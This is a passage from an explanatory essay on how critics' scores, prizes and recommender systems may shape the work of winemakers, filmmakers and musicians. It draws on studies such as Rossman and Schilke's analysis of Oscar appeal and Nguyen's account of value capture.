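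Newer models predict drinkers' ratings instead of critics'. Chromatography Online (2025) reported on research that uses a wine's chemistry to predict how consumers will rate it. Sjøgren (2025), in *Why some white wines taste better*, suggests that such an algorithm could help winemakers make better wines, including alcohol-free ones. The research covers how well chemistry predicts ratings, not whether winemakers who use such a tool end up with similar wines.

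### Did wines become more alike?

Several people in the wine trade thought chasing scores was making wines more uniform. The winemaker Margaret Davenport told the Los Angeles Times that 20 Chardonnays at the same price would taste much alike. Bill Sheffer, a client of Enologix, credited the company with improving his Cabernets but worried that everyone would end up "making all the same Chevys". McCloskey answered that he helped clients make their wine taste better, not the same.

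These are the opinions of experienced people, but none of them had compared wines systematically over time. To do that, researchers could measure the chemistry of wines made from the same vineyards before and after Parker became influential. They could also have people taste old and new vintages without labels, though the changes in wine as it ages would complicate the tasting.

They would also have to distinguish a change in style from a loss of variety. Suppose three wines used to contain 12.5%, 13% and 13.5% alcohol and now contain 14%, 14.5% and 15%. All three are stronger, perhaps because their makers wanted to please a critic who liked powerful wines, but they differ as much as before. They would be more alike only if the gaps between them had shrunk, for example if they now contained 14.4%, 14.5% and 14.6%.

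Warmer weather could also explain a change in style. Grapes gain sugar as they ripen, and more sugar means more alcohol, so a series of hot summers could make a region's wines stronger even if its winemakers ignored reviews.

However, neighbouring vineyards with much the same weather can produce very different wines. The New York Times' *The Wrath of Grapes* (2015) describes Sea Smoke, a Californian winery whose intensely flavoured wines were highly acclaimed by critics and sold for more than $100. Rajat Parr, who made wine from the vines next door, thought Sea Smoke picked its grapes far too late. He said his own wines were already fermenting in barrels before Sea Smoke had picked any. Winemakers can therefore choose how ripe their grapes are, within limits set by the weather, but this example of two neighbours doesn't show what most winemakers chose, or why. It would be better to compare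 regions that warmed equally but depended on Parker's scores to different degrees.

Parr's wines are also evidence that a dominant critic doesn't eliminate other styles, and Parker's influence on style seems to have faded. Goldstein (2010) wrote that the exaggerated style Parker championed had gone out of fashion among wine enthusiasts, but that his 100-point scale would last for generations. All of Parker's leading American competitors already used the scale.

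What earns a high score also changes when one critic takes over from another. *Napa and the new kid in town* quotes Thomas Brown, a winemaker whose wines had regularly received 100 points from Parker, on the prospect of being reviewed by Parker's colleague Antonio Galloni. Brown thought that Galloni had a more European palate and gave fewer high scores. He found the change exciting but admitted that it could be bad for wineries used to Parker's praise, including some of his own clients. With an AI model, what earns a high score changes only when developers retrain or replace the model.

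### Films that resemble Oscar nominees

Rossman and Schilke (2012), in *Close, But No Cigar*, studied 2,919 films released from 1985 to 2009 to find out whether it pays to make the kind of film that Oscar voters like. They couldn't observe the filmmakers' intentions, so they measured how closely each film resembled recent nominees.

They began with the genres and plot keywords listed on the film database IMDb. Each theme got a score based on the films that had used it in the previous five years:

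theme score = the average over those films of asinh(k) / √n,

where k is a film's number of major Oscar nominations and n is its number of themes. The function asinh works much like a logarithm but can handle films with no nominations, and it makes each further nomination count for less. Dividing by √n spreads a film's success over its themes. Adding up the scores of a new film's themes then shows how heavily it draws on material that Oscar voters have liked.

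Drama, war, history and biography films usually scored highest, while horror, science fiction, action and family films scored lowest. In 2009, the high-scoring keywords included "ambiguous-ending" and the low-scoring ones included "eaten-alive".

Rossman and Schilke combined the themes with other facts known before a film's release, such as its age rating, its distributor, the director's earlier nominations and the release date (December releases tend to get more nominations). They took the weights for all these features from the previous five years, so a film's own nominations couldn't influence its score, which they call "Oscar appeal".

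This measure predicted nominations well on average, but they also depended a lot on chance and the quality of the film. The film with the highest Oscar appeal in the sample was *Come See the Paradise* (1990), about the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. It received no nominations and did poorly at the box office.

### Nominees and near misses

About 10% of the films received at least one nomination in a major category (acting, writing, directing or Best Picture). The table shows the ratio of box office to budget implied by the researchers' regression, scaled so that a film with average Oscar appeal and no nominations equals 1. "High" means two standard deviations above average.

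| | No nominations | One nomination | Three nominations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Oscar appeal | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.89 |
| High Oscar appeal | 0.83 | 1.39 | 2.39 |

A film that closely resembled earlier nominees but wasn't nominated earned about 17% less, relative to its budget, than an ordinary film that wasn't nominated. Rossman and Schilke describe these losses as large, but judging by this figure, they were moderate in all but the most extreme cases. When the researchers left nominations out of the calculation, Oscar appeal had no significant effect on returns, because the gains of the nominated films roughly cancelled out the losses of the others.

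Nominated films may have earned more partly because they were better. Rossman and Schilke report that their results held when they controlled for a measure of quality, though no such measure is perfect.

It is harder to tell whether the makers were aiming at the Oscars, since someone might make a historical drama because she loves history. Films that studios advertised to Oscar voters had high Oscar appeal, which suggests that the measure matches the industry's idea of an Oscar film. But a studio can decide on such a campaign after the film is finished. The study therefore gives good evidence about what an Oscar strategy costs and earns, but much weaker evidence about how many people changed a film to pursue one.

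### Why prizes and ratings may have opposite effects

Rossman and Schilke compare the Oscars to a Tullock lottery, an economic model in which everyone who competes pays but only the winners get anything back. Suppose making a film to suit Oscar voters costs a studio $2 million in lost ticket sales and gives it a 20% chance of a nomination worth $10 million. On average, the studio neither gains nor loses. If the chance were higher, more studios would make such films, and the competition would bring the chance back down.

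A prize like the Oscars could make films more varied, because it gives studios more reason to finance films that voters admire and the general public doesn't. Someone making a film about fighting robots can still ignore the Oscars without losing anything.

Ratings differ from prizes, according to Rossman and Schilke, because almost everyone gains from a higher rating. A winery can sell more wine if its score rises by a point, whether from 84 or 94, so every winery has a reason to make wine closer to the critic's taste. A rating can still act partly like a prize if buyers care about a threshold. A wine-shop owner in Los Angeles told the Los Angeles Times that wines without a score over 90 were hard to sell, which would make a point near 90 worth far more than one near 80.

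This argument about variety is plausible, but the researchers measured films' returns, not their variety. The argument also holds only if the judges' taste differs from the public's, because a prize for the best-selling film would only add to the success of films that were already popular. Similarly, an AI rating trained on sales would give makers another reason to do what already sells. A prize judged by a model with unusual taste, however, might support work that the market neglects.

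### Songs written for playlists

There are many reports that musicians write for the recommender, but this is hard to tell apart from other changes in music. The Columbia Journalism Review reported in the late 2010s that songwriters were tailoring their sound to get onto specific Spotify playlists, and that this was already common in mainstream music. It relied on critics who had heard the results, and didn't count songs or describe how anyone had written one. A critic who hears a formula can't be sure whether the songwriter was thinking of a playlist, the radio or last year's hits.

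The same article mentions studies that found pop music and lyrics had become more repetitive and more alike over the past few decades. Spotify launched in 2008, so it can't have started the trend, although it may have strengthened it.

The most often cited changes are shorter songs and shorter introductions, and streaming gives musicians a financial reason for both. Spotify pays for a play only once it has lasted 30 seconds, so a long introduction is risky if listeners are likely to skip it. A three-minute song also earns as much per play as a four-minute one, and an hour of listening fits 20 three-minute songs but only 15 four-minute ones.

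These incentives come from how Spotify pays, and they would exist even if it recommended nothing. A fall in average song length therefore does not by itself show that musicians are responding to a recommender's scores. Recording formats have also influenced song length, since one side of a vinyl single holds only a few minutes of music.

The timing of the change would help separate these causes. Suppose introductions had been getting half a second shorter each year in the 20 years before streaming. If they kept shrinking at the same rate afterwards, there would be no sign that streaming had made a difference. If the rate doubled to one second a year, streaming could be responsible for up to half of the later change. Researchers could then check whether introductions shortened more for artists who get most of their plays from playlists than for artists whose fans search for them by name.

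### When competing makers specialise

Makers who compete for recommendations may end up with the same style or different ones, depending on how much their audiences differ. In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, makers serving two users with no tastes in common adopt different styles when β, which sets how steeply costs rise with quality, is above 2.

Most audiences have something in common, though. If the lists of numbers that describe two users' tastes point in directions separated by an angle θ, the threshold for β becomes

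2 / (1 − cos θ).

| Angle between the two users' tastes | Makers split up if β is above | Cost of doubling quality at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 90° (nothing in common) | 2 | 4 times as much |
| 60° | 4 | 16 times as much |
| 30° | 15 | about 31,000 times as much |
| 0° (identical) | They never split up | – |

When two audiences have fairly similar tastes, makers would find it worthwhile to serve them separately only if quality became extremely expensive. In this model, makers who specialise can earn a profit because they compete less directly with one another.

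This suggests that a single powerful critic would draw winemakers towards one style, but that several critics with different palates might draw them apart if drinkers followed different critics. It also suggests that songs written for one popular playlist would become more alike than songs whose makers rely on personal recommendations. To test the model on songs, researchers would need to know how much listeners' tastes overlap, how quickly costs rise with quality, and how the range of styles changed when a service moved from shared playlists to personal ones. The rise in costs would be especially hard to measure because there is no agreed unit of musical quality.

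They would also need to know what makers are trying to maximise. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume makers want to reach as many users as possible. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (2024) instead assumes they want engagement. A song that a few people play constantly might then be worth more than one that many people try once, which would give its maker more reason to serve a small audience well.

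### Changing the work or changing the aim

Economic models of this kind assume that makers know what they want and use the score to get it. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes people whose aims change. Value capture happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begins to pursue that version instead. Nguyen's opening example is a couple on holiday in Europe who refused to go to the opera with a friend because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than opera or friendship.

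Nguyen thinks the harm is that people stop working out for themselves what they value. They no longer adjust their aims in light of their own experience, and instead "buy our values off the rack". A winemaker would stop asking whether a wine expresses the vineyard, or whether she likes drinking it, and ask only what it will score.

Working for a score isn't enough to show that it has captured a maker's values. Sheffer told the Los Angeles Times that a winemaker can't make wine only for himself and has to make "a handful that critics like". He seems to have kept his own standard and treated the critics' as a commercial requirement. Fetzer's bonuses might have captured its winemakers' values, or the winemakers might have aimed for scores only as long as they were paid to.

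To tell these apart, researchers would have to see what makers do when the score no longer matters. A winemaker who goes back to an earlier style after the bonus ends was probably following the incentive. One who keeps the new style may have been captured, but she may also have come to like it for good reasons, or her customers may now expect it. Interviews could help, especially if researchers had also asked the same people, before the bonus began, what they were aiming for.

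The same approach would work for AI ratings. The pixel-image experiment by Gautheron and colleagues couldn't show whether people's own aims had changed, because the task told them to please later participants. Writers who cut dashes to avoid being flagged by an AI detector may likewise still like dashes. Researchers could recruit novelists, show a random half of them an AI quality rating after each draft, and have readers who can't see the ratings compare the finished books. They could then take the ratings away and ask both groups to write something that nobody would score. If the first group's new stories still had the features that had earned high ratings, and the other group's didn't, that would suggest the ratings had changed the writers' own aims as well as their tactics.
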